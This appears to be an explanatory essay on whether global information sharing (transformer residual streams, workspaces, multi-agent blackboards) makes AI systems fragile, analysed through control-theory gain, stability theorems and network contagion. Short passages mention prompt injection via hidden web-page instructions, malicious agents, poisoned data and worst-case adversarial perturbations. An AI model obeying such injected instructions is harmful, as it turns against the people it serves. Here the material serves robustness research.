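# Does global information sharing make agent architectures fragile to internal perturbation?

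## Shared internal state and the argument that it makes systems fragile

In many AI systems, each part can write results to a common internal record, which the other parts read and build on. The layers of a language model work this way, as do the modules of some experimental agents and the members of agent teams that post messages to one log. Global sharing, or broadcast, means that all or most parts of a system can read one part's state. The shared state is the store or channel they read.

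An error in a store shared by an agent's modules can affect every module that reads it, whereas an error in one module's private store directly affects only that module. Global sharing might therefore make a system fragile, meaning that it loses function under a disturbance that is small compared with its normal signal. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, makes this case about a small artificial agent whose accuracy fell from 100 to 75 percent under internal noise only about 4 percent the size of the signal. Phua writes that the agent's shared store "broadcasts information globally, but it also broadcasts noise globally".

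### Three kinds of shared state

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, passes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

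*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a pattern representing "spider" appears in the residual stream partway through the layers, and later layers use it to arrive at 8. When Anthropic's researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

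A global workspace is a limited-capacity store that sends its contents to many specialised modules. Phua's agent has a very small one, with four slots of sixteen numbers each. The agent moves about a simulated room, sees two cues early on, and later has to report them one after the other. Phua designed the agent so that the cues enter only through the workspace, which is therefore the only source of information about them for the part that chooses actions.

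Agent teams share state on a larger scale. A blackboard is a common record where agents post results for all the others to read. *Terrarium*, a test environment for language-model agents (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), includes a task in which agents with private preferences schedule meetings. The agents post messages to blackboards, read what the others have posted, and then pick time slots. The team's score depends on how well all the slots fit together.

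### Where the designs came from and why people use them

The blackboard dates from a 1970s speech-recognition program at Carnegie-Mellon University. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a set of independent programs called knowledge sources. One proposes syllables from segments of sound, another proposes words from syllables, and another attempts to parse strings of words into phrases. Each program runs when something it can use appears on the blackboard, without being called by another program. It then posts its own hypothesis there, with a time span and a credibility rating, and that hypothesis may trigger other programs.

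Sharing helped because the sound was noisy and every program made mistakes, so no single kind of knowledge was enough to determine what the speaker had said. Each kind could rule out a few alternatives, and together they could often leave only one. Because only the board connected the programs, different people could write and test them separately. A word found by one program could also be used in several competing phrases without being found again.

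The psychologist Bernard Baars applied the idea to the mind. In passages from a 1988 book, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), he proposes that conscious experience is associated with a "global workspace", which he likens to a classroom blackboard or a television station. In his theory, the brain consists of many unconscious, specialized processors with no executive in charge. They still need a central place to exchange messages, and Baars cites the Hearsay researchers on what it might look like.

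Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, divide the workspace's job into uptake (modules compete to get information in, because space is limited), processing, and broadcast back to the modules. They contrast this with a pairwise architecture, in which modules connect to each other directly. Ten modules need 45 links if every pair is connected, but only ten if each connects to one workspace. Programmers have built workspace systems since the 1990s, including CMattie, which scheduled university seminars by exchanging messages in ordinary language.

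Nakamura and colleagues trace their blackboards back to Hearsay-II, with language models replacing its syllable and word programs. The residual stream comes from a separate line of neural networks that carried information past their layers by addition. Yet something like a workspace seems to form inside it without being designed. Anthropic's full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies a small set of patterns in the stream, each tied to a word, that the model can report and use in reasoning. About 25 of them are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream. This only partly matches Baars's theory, since a transformer has no clearly separate specialist modules. But if training produces a write-once, read-by-many format that nobody designed, the format is probably useful.

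### Noise, honest error and tampering

An internal perturbation changes a system's internal state rather than its input. A blurred camera image, for example, is an input perturbation. Phua tested internal perturbation by adding random numbers to the workspace slots after the agent had written to them and before it read them back, leaving the agent's view of the room unchanged. Defences at the input, such as an image encoder trained to handle blur, act before the shared state and so cannot catch a fault that starts there.

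In a team of agents, whether a perturbation is internal or external depends on what counts as the system. A message from one agent to another is input for the agent that receives it, but internal state for the team. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page starts as external input and becomes an internal perturbation once an agent copies it onto the shared board.

Internal perturbations also differ in their source. Noise is random and unrelated to the content it disturbs. Honest error comes from a part that works as designed but still gets something wrong. Hearsay-II had many such errors. Its first-pass word finder proposed only about three quarters of the words actually spoken, and on average it ranked a correct word fourth or fifth against twenty or so wrong ones. Tampering is a change that someone chooses for its effect. Nakamura and colleagues list several routes, including malicious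 agents inside the team, compromised communication between honest agents, and poisoned data.

We cannot infer how well a system tolerates random noise, deliberate attack or honest error from how well it tolerates one of the others. Random noise is spread across every direction of the shared state, and many of those directions may have no effect on the components that read it. An attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in the direction that does the most damage. An honest error may be the hardest to detect, because it arrives in the normal format from a source that is usually right.

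### The argument in three premises

Spelled out, the argument for fragility goes like this:

1. **Reach.** A disturbance in the shared state gets to every part that reads it.
2. **Response.** The readers act on the disturbance without correcting it.
3. **Combination.** Their responses add up, or return to the shared state and go round again.

Therefore a small disturbance in the shared state becomes a large failure of the system.

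The reach premise does not establish the conclusion on its own. People tend to stop at it, perhaps because it is the one premise that is plainly true of a broadcast system. Suppose the big clock in a railway station runs four minutes slow. Everyone on the concourse can see it, so its reach is complete. But most passengers go by their phones, and most of those who use the clock have left themselves more than four minutes to spare, so the error has almost no effect.

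Now suppose that everybody trusts the clock, including the drivers. The trains leave four minutes late, the passengers arrive four minutes late, and they still catch their trains. Passengers are stranded only if the drivers keep correct time while the passengers rely on the clock and leave themselves little time to spare. The same error, reaching the same people, can cause no failure, a harmless delay, or many missed trains, depending on who responds to it and how their responses combine.

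In AI systems, even how far an error can spread is limited. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. But only later layers can read it, so an error that enters at layer 45 of 50 can affect only the last five layers. On a blackboard, the spread depends on which agents have access. Terrarium spreads its agents over several boards, partly because a single shared board could fill each agent's working text with irrelevant conversation.

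The response premise is the most doubtful, because a component may be able to read a disturbance without acting on it. Elhage and colleagues note that parts of a transformer can use separate subspaces of the residual stream (roughly, separate sets of directions) and so avoid interacting. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information from the stream by reading what another layer has written and adding its negative.

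The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effect on a model unless its direction is also known. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers split the pattern for a concept into the parts inside and outside the workspace-like set, scaled both to the same size, and used each to try to change what the model said it was thinking of. The inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, and the outside part did so in 5 percent.

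Hearsay-II illustrates that programs reading a shared board can correct bad entries only if they have some way to tell them from good ones. Its designers expected errors on the board and gave the programs means to deal with them. For example, a quick, approximate grammar check picked out promising word strings, and a full grammar then rejected those that the quick check had wrongly let through. But in earlier versions, programs passed low-level guesses up and down the board as soon as they appeared. Erman and colleagues found that this did harm because the credibility ratings at those levels were too inaccurate to steer the search. The final version completed each low level before starting the next.

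Combination is harder to define because "add up" covers different cases. Averaging over ten readers shrinks the error if their mistakes are unrelated, but not if all ten took the same mistake from the shared state. Even then, the error isn't necessarily amplified, because the readers' responses to the correct content also add up. If error and signal grow in proportion, the error's share of the total stays the same.

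The error can gain influence only if something favours it, and one possibility is false corroboration. Hearsay-II raised its confidence in hypotheses that supported one another, which is sensible when the supporting hypotheses rest on separate evidence. If they all rest on one wrong entry, their agreement adds no evidence, but the system may raise its confidence anyway.

Feedback loops are another possible source of fragility. Agents that share a blackboard repeatedly read from it and write to it, so an error can return to the agent that made it, with additions, in each round. A single pass through a transformer has no such loop because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Feedback occurs when the model reads the token it has just produced. An error that never reaches the output text therefore has a limited number of steps in which to grow, so the fragility argument may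 be much stronger for agent teams than for the inside of a language model.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow even if all three premises are true, because none of them is quantitative. For example, if ten readers each acted on a disturbance without correcting it but passed on only a tenth of it, their combined effect would be no larger than the original disturbance.

### Fragility and useful sensitivity

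Designers may also want a change in the shared state to change everything downstream. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and in each case swapped the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The same edit redirected four different computations, and each used it correctly.

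The swap replaced one concept with another at full strength, and the components that read the shared state responded to the new concept as they should, so the system should not be called fragile on this evidence. It would be fragile if a perturbation too weak to represent "China" or any other concept still ruined the answers. Distinguishing the two cases requires applying perturbations of different sizes and checking whether the output still makes sense given what the shared state now holds.

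At the opposite extreme, disturbing the shared state does no harm because nothing depends on it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a trained model with all the components of a global workspace: specialised modules, a small store they compete for, and a broadcast that every module receives. The model answered every test case. Setting the broadcast to zero, about as large a disturbance as possible, changed none of its outputs because the information could reach the answer by other routes. In a companion design that closed off those routes, the trained models did depend on their workspace.

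In real models, some skills depend on a shared workspace and others don't. Anthropic showed a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace-like patterns. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. That skill was robust to the edit because it doesn't use the workspace, which also means it gains nothing from it. Deleting the workspace contents left the model's fluency intact but reduced its multi-step reasoning to near zero.

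A system may therefore score high on robustness either because the components that read the shared state filter out disturbances or because they hardly read it at all. Meaningfully changing the shared content and checking whether the output changes accordingly will distinguish the two.

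## How much a system enlarges a disturbance

Testing the fragility argument requires measuring how strongly each reader responds to an error and how much the whole system enlarges it. Control engineers measure both as gain, which is the size of the resulting change divided by the size of the disturbance that caused it. If an error of 0.1 in the shared state changes a reader's output by 0.3, the reader's gain for that error is 3.

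### Worst-case gain and local gain

A part can respond strongly to one disturbance and not at all to another of the same size, so a guarantee has to use the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) define the gain of a neural network that controls a machine as this ratio, taken over all nonzero inputs. They measure the size of a signal with a norm, which is a rule that gives a length to a list of numbers. Their norm is the square root of the sum of the signal's squared values over time.

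In a linear system, the output is a fixed matrix times the input, so the worst-case gain is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A matrix that doubles vectors in one direction and halves them in every perpendicular direction has a worst-case gain of 2, even if it shrinks most disturbances.

Neural networks usually respond to a very small disturbance almost as a linear system would. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response at a particular state. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. The spectral norm of the Jacobian is the local gain, the largest factor by which the network can multiply the size of a very small disturbance around that state. The local gain can vary a lot between states. For example, a part whose output shifts sharply toward the higher of two scores has a high local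 gain when the scores are nearly tied, and a gain close to zero when one is much higher.

Suppose the shared state holds 100 numbers, and a component that reads it responds to only one direction in that state, with a gain of 10. An attacker who knows the direction can turn a disturbance of 0.1 into an output change of 1. Random noise of the same total size typically has about a tenth of its length along that direction (1/√100), so it changes the output by about 0.1, an effective gain of about 1. A test with random noise could therefore understate the component's worst-case gain by a factor of ten.

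Takase and colleagues multiply the spectral norms of a network's layers to get an upper limit on its gain. Ten layers with a norm of 1.5 each give a limit of about 58. The true gain may be far lower, because it reaches the limit only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

### Sixteen readers of one value

Now suppose 16 parts read the same value from the shared state, each with a gain of 1, and the value is off by 0.1. Every output moves by 0.1. For comparison, give each part a private copy instead, with its own independent error of about 0.1. The change in the combined output is then:

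| | One common error | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs summed | 1.6 | about 0.4 |
| Outputs averaged | 0.1 | about 0.025 |

Independent errors partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of readers, here 4, rather than with the number itself.

If each reader also carries a signal of 1, the common error is 10 percent of the combined signal and independent errors are about 2.5 percent, whether the readers are summed or averaged. Sharing therefore makes the error four times as large as it would be with separate copies in this example, and that ratio grows with the square root of the number of readers.

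Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had copies of a small language model update a three-field record through 12 steps in three arrangements. In the chain, one agent handled each step and passed the record on. In the star, four agents proposed an update at every step and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. If the agents' errors are independent, averaging four of them should halve the total error. Over 100 trials of each arrangement, the chain's total error was about 1.8 times the star's and 1.7 times the mesh's, a little under the predicted factor of two.

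Averaging could help only with errors that the agents made in the current step. All four agents in the star read the same record from the previous step, so they all shared any error in it, and the judge could not spot that error by comparing them.

### When the disturbance comes back

Suppose parts A and B read each other, and a lasting disturbance gets into A. It changes B, and B's change comes back to A as the original disturbance multiplied by the loop gain, g, which is A's gain times B's. Each further trip around the loop multiplies it by g again. In the worst case, the total is the original disturbance times 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the disturbance, and a loop gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If g is 1 or above, the series has no finite sum.

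By the small-gain theorem, if the worst-case gains of two systems connected in a loop multiply to less than 1, a limited disturbance can produce only a limited response. One gain can be large if the other is small enough. For example, a part with a gain of 4 is safe in a loop with a part whose gain is 0.2, since the product is 0.8.

A system can be stable in this sense and still be fragile. A loop gain of 0.99 satisfies the theorem, but the loop can enlarge a lasting disturbance a hundredfold.

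*An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extends the theorem to any finite number of parts. It puts the gains in a matrix, with the gain from part j to part i in row i and column j. When the gains are constant, the square of the matrix gives the combined gains along all two-step routes, the cube gives those along all three-step routes, and so on. If the matrix's spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1, the sum over routes of all lengths is finite and the network is stable. For two parts that read each other, the spectral radius is the square root of the product of their gains, so this condition is the same as the original one. *Small-gain theorem for stability, cooperative control and distributed observation of infinite networks* (Noroozi, Mironchenko and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for infinite networks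 and notes that some other conditions that are sufficient for every finite network fail for infinite ones.

A gain that varies with the size of the disturbance needs a safety margin below 1. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give an example of two parts whose gains are below 1 at every size but approach 1 as the disturbance grows. At a size of 10, each gain is about 0.99995, and a constant input of less than 0.0005 can hold both parts at that size forever. This system would pass a check that only requires the loop gain to be below 1 at each size.

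Checking loops one at a time can also miss instability. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (2026) studies rebalancing trades that move market prices and so trigger more trades, but its result holds for any matrix of non-negative gains. Suppose two loops each have a gain of 0.7. If each also affects the other with a gain of 0.4, the spectral radius is 1.1, so disturbances grow, even though a supervisor watching either loop alone would see a stable system. If only one loop affects the other, the spectral radius stays at 0.7, because the error passed to the second loop never returns to the first.

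### Team size and how agents combine what they read

The same arithmetic applies to agents that read one another's posts. Suppose that in every round each agent keeps half of its own error and adds a tenth of every other agent's. If all the agents hold the same error, a round multiplies it by 0.5 plus 0.1 for each of the other agents. With four agents the factor is 0.8 and the error fades. With six it is 1, and with ten it is 1.4. After ten rounds, a common error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01 in the team of four and grows to about 2.9 in the team of ten, even though each agent influences each of the others equally strongly in both teams.

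Only the part of the error that all agents share grows. Differences between agents, which cancel out across the team, shrink to 0.4 times their size each round, whatever the size of the team. An error that starts in one agent has both parts. In the team of ten, an error of 1 in a single agent consists of a common error of 0.1 plus differences that soon die away, so ten rounds later every agent is wrong by about 2.9.

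If each agent still keeps half of its own error but adds a tenth of the average of the others' errors, instead of a tenth of each, the factor is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for a team of any size. Every agent receives information from all the others in both versions, but only the version that adds a tenth of each error becomes unstable as the team grows.

Whether real agents are closer to adding or averaging is an empirical question. An agent is adding if it grows more convinced each time another colleague repeats a claim, and averaging if its confidence depends on the share of colleagues who support the claim.

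If the parts communicate only through one number in a shared store, the loop gain is the sum of each part's contribution, which is how strongly the part responds to the number multiplied by how strongly it changes the number in return. Ten parts that each contribute 0.1 bring the loop gain to 1. A part that reads the store but never writes to it contributes nothing. A designer can therefore add any number of such readers without bringing the loop closer to instability, although each one increases a disturbance's reach.

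### Large systems with random connections

The best-known argument that dense connection causes instability comes from ecology. In 1970 Gardner and Ashby ran computer simulations in which adding connections to a system affected its stability. In 1972 Robert May gave a general condition for stability, which Thorne (2026) restates in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* In this model, each of n species returns to its usual level at rate d after a disturbance. Any two species interact with probability C, and interaction strengths are random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For large n, the system is stable only if d is greater than σ√(nC).

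Suppose d is 1 and σ is 0.1. If every species affects every other (C = 1), the limit is about 100 species. If only a tenth of the possible connections exist (C = 0.1), it is about 1,000. A designer who wants every component connected to every other therefore has to weaken each connection in proportion to 1/√n as the system grows.

The square root appears because random influences partly cancel, as the independent errors of the 16 readers did. If the influences between agents in the previous section's team had random signs and a standard deviation of 0.1, the team would stay stable up to roughly 25 members. It reached its limit at six when all the influences pushed the same way.

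May's assumption that influences are independent fits a shared store badly. When one part writes a wrong value, every part that reads it gets the same wrong value, and parts that were built or trained alike will tend to respond in the same direction. The system may then be much closer to the limit of six than to the limit of 25.

The structure of interactions can also make a system more stable. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) examines how stability changes when the two directions of an interaction are related. In a predator–prey pair, more prey means more predators, but more predators means less prey. Such opposed effects stabilise a system, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. As Thorne presents their formula, the interaction term in May's threshold is multiplied by one plus the correlation between the two directions, so at a correlation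 of −0.5 the system tolerates interactions twice as strong. Allesina and Tang also show that a network of any size can be stable if predators and prey are coupled tightly enough.

Two agents that endorse each other's claims are probably the closest equivalent to mutual benefit. A writer and a critic resemble prey and predator, because the critic objects more when the writer makes more errors, and those objections reduce the errors.

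Thorne gives a stability test for a particular system rather than for a random collection of systems. The test splits each pair of influences into an equal and opposite part, which it ignores, and a remainder. If one species raises a second by 0.8 and the second lowers the first by 0.7, the remainder is half the difference, 0.05. The system is certainly stable if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of remainders is smaller than the slowest species' own rate of return.

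### Growth in a stable system

A system can meet every condition for long-run stability and still temporarily enlarge a disturbance. For example, two agents, A and B, might each keep half of their own error from round to round. B also passes its error to A, multiplied by four, and A passes nothing back. No loop connects them, and the spectral radius is 0.5. But if B starts with an error of 1, A's error over the next six rounds is 4, 4, 3, 2, 1.25 and 0.75. The error eventually fades, but a payment sent in round two would be made while A's error is four times the original disturbance.

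The eigenvectors of a matrix are the patterns that it scales without changing their direction. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) traces temporary growth to eigenvectors that are not at right angles. A small disturbance can then consist of two large patterns that nearly cancel. If one fades faster than the other, they stop cancelling and the disturbance grows, even though both patterns are shrinking. Matrices whose eigenvectors can't be chosen at right angles are called non-normal, and one-way influence is a common source of them.

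For systems that change continuously, *Patterns of non-normality in networked systems* (2018) gives a test for this growth. The test uses the largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrix and its transpose (its mirror image across the diagonal). If that eigenvalue is above zero, some disturbances grow at first. Thorne's test requires the same eigenvalue to be below zero, so a system that passes it has no temporary growth either. For agents that act in rounds, the matching test is whether the spectral norm is above 1. In the two-agent example, it is a little over 4.

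Temporary growth matters most when the linear description holds only for small disturbances. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) explains that this growth can carry a system out of the range where it would have recovered, so even a small disturbance can push a nominally stable system away from its equilibrium.

A cascade, in which each part affects only later ones, is the extreme case, with a spectral radius of zero. Dashkovskiy and colleagues show that a cascade of stable parts is stable at any length. But ten parts that each double what they receive turn an error of 0.001 into one of about 1. Vehicle platoons face the same problem when a spacing error grows from car to car. A single pass through a transformer is a cascade of layers, so it is also stable in this sense, however much it enlarges an error. Loop conditions therefore don't determine how much an error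 grows in the residual stream, and researchers have to measure the gain directly.

The spectral radius also leaves out errors that agents keep making. Parks and Alharthi used a spectral measure to predict that their chain would accumulate the least error because it had no loops, but it accumulated the most. The measure describes what happens to an error already in the system, whereas most of the chain's error came from new mistakes at every step.

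They also deliberately added 15 to one number in the record. The final value moved by about 240 in the chain and the mesh and by about 440 in the star, roughly 16 and 30 times the disturbance. Some of that change would have appeared without the disturbance, since the agents chose their words partly at random. Still, the star had both the lowest accumulated error and the highest sensitivity to a deliberate disturbance. Ranking the three arrangements by condition number (the most a matrix can stretch a vector divided by the least) gave the correct order of sensitivity, but a random guess would do so one time in six.

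### Models of language-model agents

Several papers apply these conditions to language-model agents. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves that small errors in an agent's modules stay bounded if the spectral radius of the matrix linking the modules is below 1. The errors can grow without limit if the matrix has an eigenvalue that is exactly 1 or has an absolute value above 1, and the errors have a component along the corresponding eigenvector. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) finds the same threshold for a matrix built from the probabilities that agents adopt one another's claims. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) also finds this threshold, using a model in which agents can drop a false claim as well as adopt one.

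The mathematics in these papers is sound, but it doesn't establish that a fixed matrix describes what agents do with one another's text. At best, such a matrix describes the early spread of an error, because an agent's belief in a false claim can't keep doubling each round.

Small-gain conditions are also sufficient but not necessary for stability, because they use the size of each response and ignore its sign. Suppose an error fades by itself at rate 1, and a critic pushes against it with a strength of 5. The two gains are 1 and 5, so their product is 5, which fails the small-gain test because it is not below 1. But the critic's push adds to the natural recovery, so the error fades at rate 6. A team with a loop gain above 1 can therefore still be stable, particularly if some of its members correct the others.

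Correction can enlarge an error if it arrives late. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models agents that move towards one another's beliefs while a verifier pushes each of them towards the truth, based on what they believed some rounds earlier. If each round the verifier subtracts half of the error recorded five rounds earlier, and the error has been 1 for some time, two rounds of correction bring it to zero. But the verifier is still reacting to the old error, so it keeps pushing until the agents are wrong by 2.25 in the other direction, and the next swing is larger.

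For errors that discussion between the agents hardly reduces, Itkin derives exactly how strong a correction can be before the loop becomes unstable. The limit is twice the error if the correction is immediate, 1 times the error with a delay of one round, 0.618 times with two rounds, and about 0.285 times with five. The linear model is stable below this limit and unstable above it, whereas a small-gain condition only guarantees stability when it is met.

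Itkin then put six language models in such a loop. Groups of agents estimated eight numerical quantities. A program with access to the true answers computed a correction of half the error, which the agents were prompted to follow. With a five-round delay, the estimates overshot the true values in both directions in at least 96 percent of runs for five of the models and in 58 percent for the sixth. With no delay, they did so in at most 4 percent. The instability came from the imposed correction rule, and the agents passed it on by following the rule.

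In a more natural test with 400 factual questions, another copy of the model acted as the verifier. Itkin could not determine whether delay made the agents' errors fluctuate more or less, mainly because the agents declined to answer so often. The thresholds also assume that any two agents influence each other equally, which excludes many of the non-normal networks where temporary growth occurs.

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) consider a single agent that controls a physical system and can retune its controller, switch strategies, call slow tools or redesign its own workflow. They prove that the system is stable if its natural rate of recovery exceeds the total slowdown these activities cause. For instance, each switch may multiply the disturbance by some factor, so the disturbance must shrink by more than that factor before the next switch. Delay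 slows this recovery and lengthens the wait. Eslami and Yu call the total slowdown a stability budget. It could exceed the natural rate of recovery even if each activity stays within a limit that is safe by itself.

In a small simulation, Eslami and Yu's formula required an average of 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. The two figures are close, but the simulated system had two variables and known equations. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in the budget may be hard to bound for a language model, and they set errors of interpretation to zero.

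Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey engineering systems in which a language model sets goals for a fast conventional controller. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance that is unlikely to exceed a given size. If the controller can withstand disturbances of that size, the whole system should stay near its target. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

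### Measuring the distance between two texts

All of these results require a measure of how large a disturbance is. Vectors, such as the residual stream, have standard norms, but text has no natural one. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is unsafe" differ by two letters, while a page-long paraphrase of the first sentence may change nothing that matters. An agent that closes the bridge after reading "unsafe" has an enormous gain if we measure the disturbance in letters, but its response is proportionate if we measure the change in meaning.

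One remedy is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers a model produces to represent the text's meaning, and measure the distance between the embeddings. *Agent-Omit* (2026), which aims to save money by leaving out parts of an agent's history, does this and then assumes that the agent's success changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance. All its proofs about the harm from an omission depend on that assumption. The two sentences about the bridge could easily violate it, because they are about the same subject and an embedding might place them close together.

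*Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) defines the distance between a model's outputs before and after a change as the largest difference in the probability that the model gives to any outcome. This has the advantage of depending on the model's behaviour rather than on the look of the text. Sorting the outputs into fixed categories, such as "close the bridge" and "leave it open", can't increase the distance. For more complicated summaries of the outputs, researchers still have to estimate or prove a limit on how much the distance can grow.

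Even with an agreed distance, a worst-case gain is hard to establish by testing. Each test gives the ratio for one disturbance, so the largest ratio found is only a lower limit on the gain. Experiments can therefore show that a system is fragile, but they can show that it is robust only against the kinds of disturbance they tried. Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives an upper limit, but for today's agents it is often too high to be useful. Takase and colleagues describe the stability condition based on this limit as highly conservative, and they warn that a controller trained to satisfy it may perform poorly.

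## How failures cascade through networks

Gain works well as a measure for disturbances that can be of any size, such as noise in a vector. Many failures are closer to all-or-nothing. An agent accepts a false claim or rejects it, and a server is running or down. Network scientists study how such failures pass along the links between parts, which they call nodes. They use "cascade" to mean a failure or false belief that spreads from node to node, whereas control engineers use it to mean a one-way chain.

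Adding links can make a cascade far more likely or stop it almost at once, depending on how failures spread between nodes.

### When one contact is enough

In simple contagion, each contact with an affected node has its own chance of passing on the failure, as with a cold. For a false claim in a team of agents, let β be the chance per round that an agent adopts the claim from one agent it reads that holds it, and let δ be the chance per round that an agent holding the claim drops it.

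While few agents hold the claim, an agent's chance of holding it in the next round has two parts. The first is 1 − δ times its present chance. The second is β times the sum of the chances for all the agents it reads. For the whole team, each round therefore multiplies the list of chances by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA. Here I is the identity matrix, and A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. If λ₁ is the spectral radius of A, the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is 1 − δ + βλ₁. The claim dies out if this is below 1, which means that

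β/δ < 1/λ₁.

The epidemic threshold is 1/λ₁. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) shows that λ₁ captures the network's effect for a wide range of diseases, including those that people can't catch twice. The threshold is therefore the same whether or not an agent can accept a claim again after dropping it.

In a ring, where each agent reads its two neighbours, λ₁ is 2 however many agents there are. In a complete network, where each agent reads all the others, λ₁ is the number of agents minus one. Suppose there are 20 agents, β is 0.05 and δ is 0.3. The expected number of believers in the ring is multiplied by 0.8 each round, so the claim fades. In the complete network, the factor starts at 1.65. To keep the claim from spreading there, β would have to be below about 0.016, compared with 0.15 in the ring.

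Adding a link never lowers λ₁, so in this model more sharing never protects a team. Where the links go also matters. A star, in which one central agent exchanges messages with 19 others, has one fewer link than the ring, but its λ₁ is about 4.4. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that λ₁ can't exceed the number of links the best-connected node has, so a network without hubs limits how easily a claim can spread.

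*Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (Van Mieghem, 2014) shows that the formula's threshold, 1/λ₁, is only a lower limit on the true threshold. It is very accurate for a complete network and less so for a star. The gap arises because the derivation treats agents as independent, whereas believers tend to be neighbours. In a ring, for example, an agent that has just accepted a claim from its left neighbour can usually pass it on only to the right. *The Contact Process on Random Graphs and Galton-Watson Trees* (2018) notes that the true threshold on an infinite line is well above the predicted one. A large ring therefore probably resists false claims better than the formula suggests.

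Van Mieghem also notes that an infection in a finite network always disappears eventually, which here means that all the agents happen to drop the claim. Well above the threshold, though, this can take far longer than the team's task.

Simple contagion describes software agents only if a single source can convince an agent and each further source adds a separate chance of convincing it. *From Spark to Fire* assumes this in its model of false claims. The assumption probably fits an instruction hidden in a message well, since an agent may need to read the instruction only once to obey it.

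The chance per source, β, must also stay the same as an agent reads more sources, which may not be true for people. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) cites evidence that highly connected Twitter users are less likely to share any given message because their attention is divided. If an agent with k sources has a β of 0.1/k for each, then βλ₁ is 0.1 in both the ring and the complete network, and the extra links make no difference to the threshold.

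### When it takes several contacts

People often wait for several others to act before they follow, for instance when choosing a restaurant or a new technology. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models this by giving each node a threshold, φ. A node switches once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours has switched, and it never switches back.

Watts calls a node vulnerable if it switches as soon as one neighbour does. At a threshold of 0.18, which Watts used in many of the calculations, a node with five neighbours is vulnerable because one in five is 0.2, but a node with six is not, because one in six is about 0.17.

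If the 20 agents follow this rule in a ring, each neighbour is half of what an agent reads, so a single false belief spreads to every agent. In the complete network, one believer is about 5 percent of what each of the others reads, and nobody switches. Simple contagion does the reverse, spreading more easily when agents have more links. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the same critical value for both mechanisms in random networks, 1 divided by the average number of links. A disease spreads widely if its infectiousness is above that value, whereas a threshold cascade requires φ to be below it.

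The complete network is safe only if the seed, the set of nodes that fail first, is small. If four of the 20 agents start with the false claim, each of the other 16 sees that 21 percent of its neighbors hold it, and all 16 switch in the next round. A single wrong entry in a shared store could mislead all four at once, so a common error can exceed a threshold that one agent's private error would not reach.

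In random networks, which lie between the ring and the complete network, a small seed can start a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the network. Watts's condition for this uses the average number of onward links from a node reached by following a random link, counting zero if the node isn't vulnerable. A large cascade is possible if that average is above 1. Denser networks have more onward links per node but fewer vulnerable nodes, so the condition holds only in a middle range of densities. With a threshold of 0.18, that range runs from an average of about one neighbour per node to about six.

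Near the top of that range, almost every seed is surrounded by nodes that a single neighbour can't switch, so it spreads no further. Very occasionally, a seed touches the remaining vulnerable cluster and switches all of it. Many of the stable nodes then have several switched neighbours, so they switch too. Because the network is so well connected, the cascade can reach almost every node. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours each, Watts found one cascade that spread through nearly the entire network. The other trials produced only small ones.

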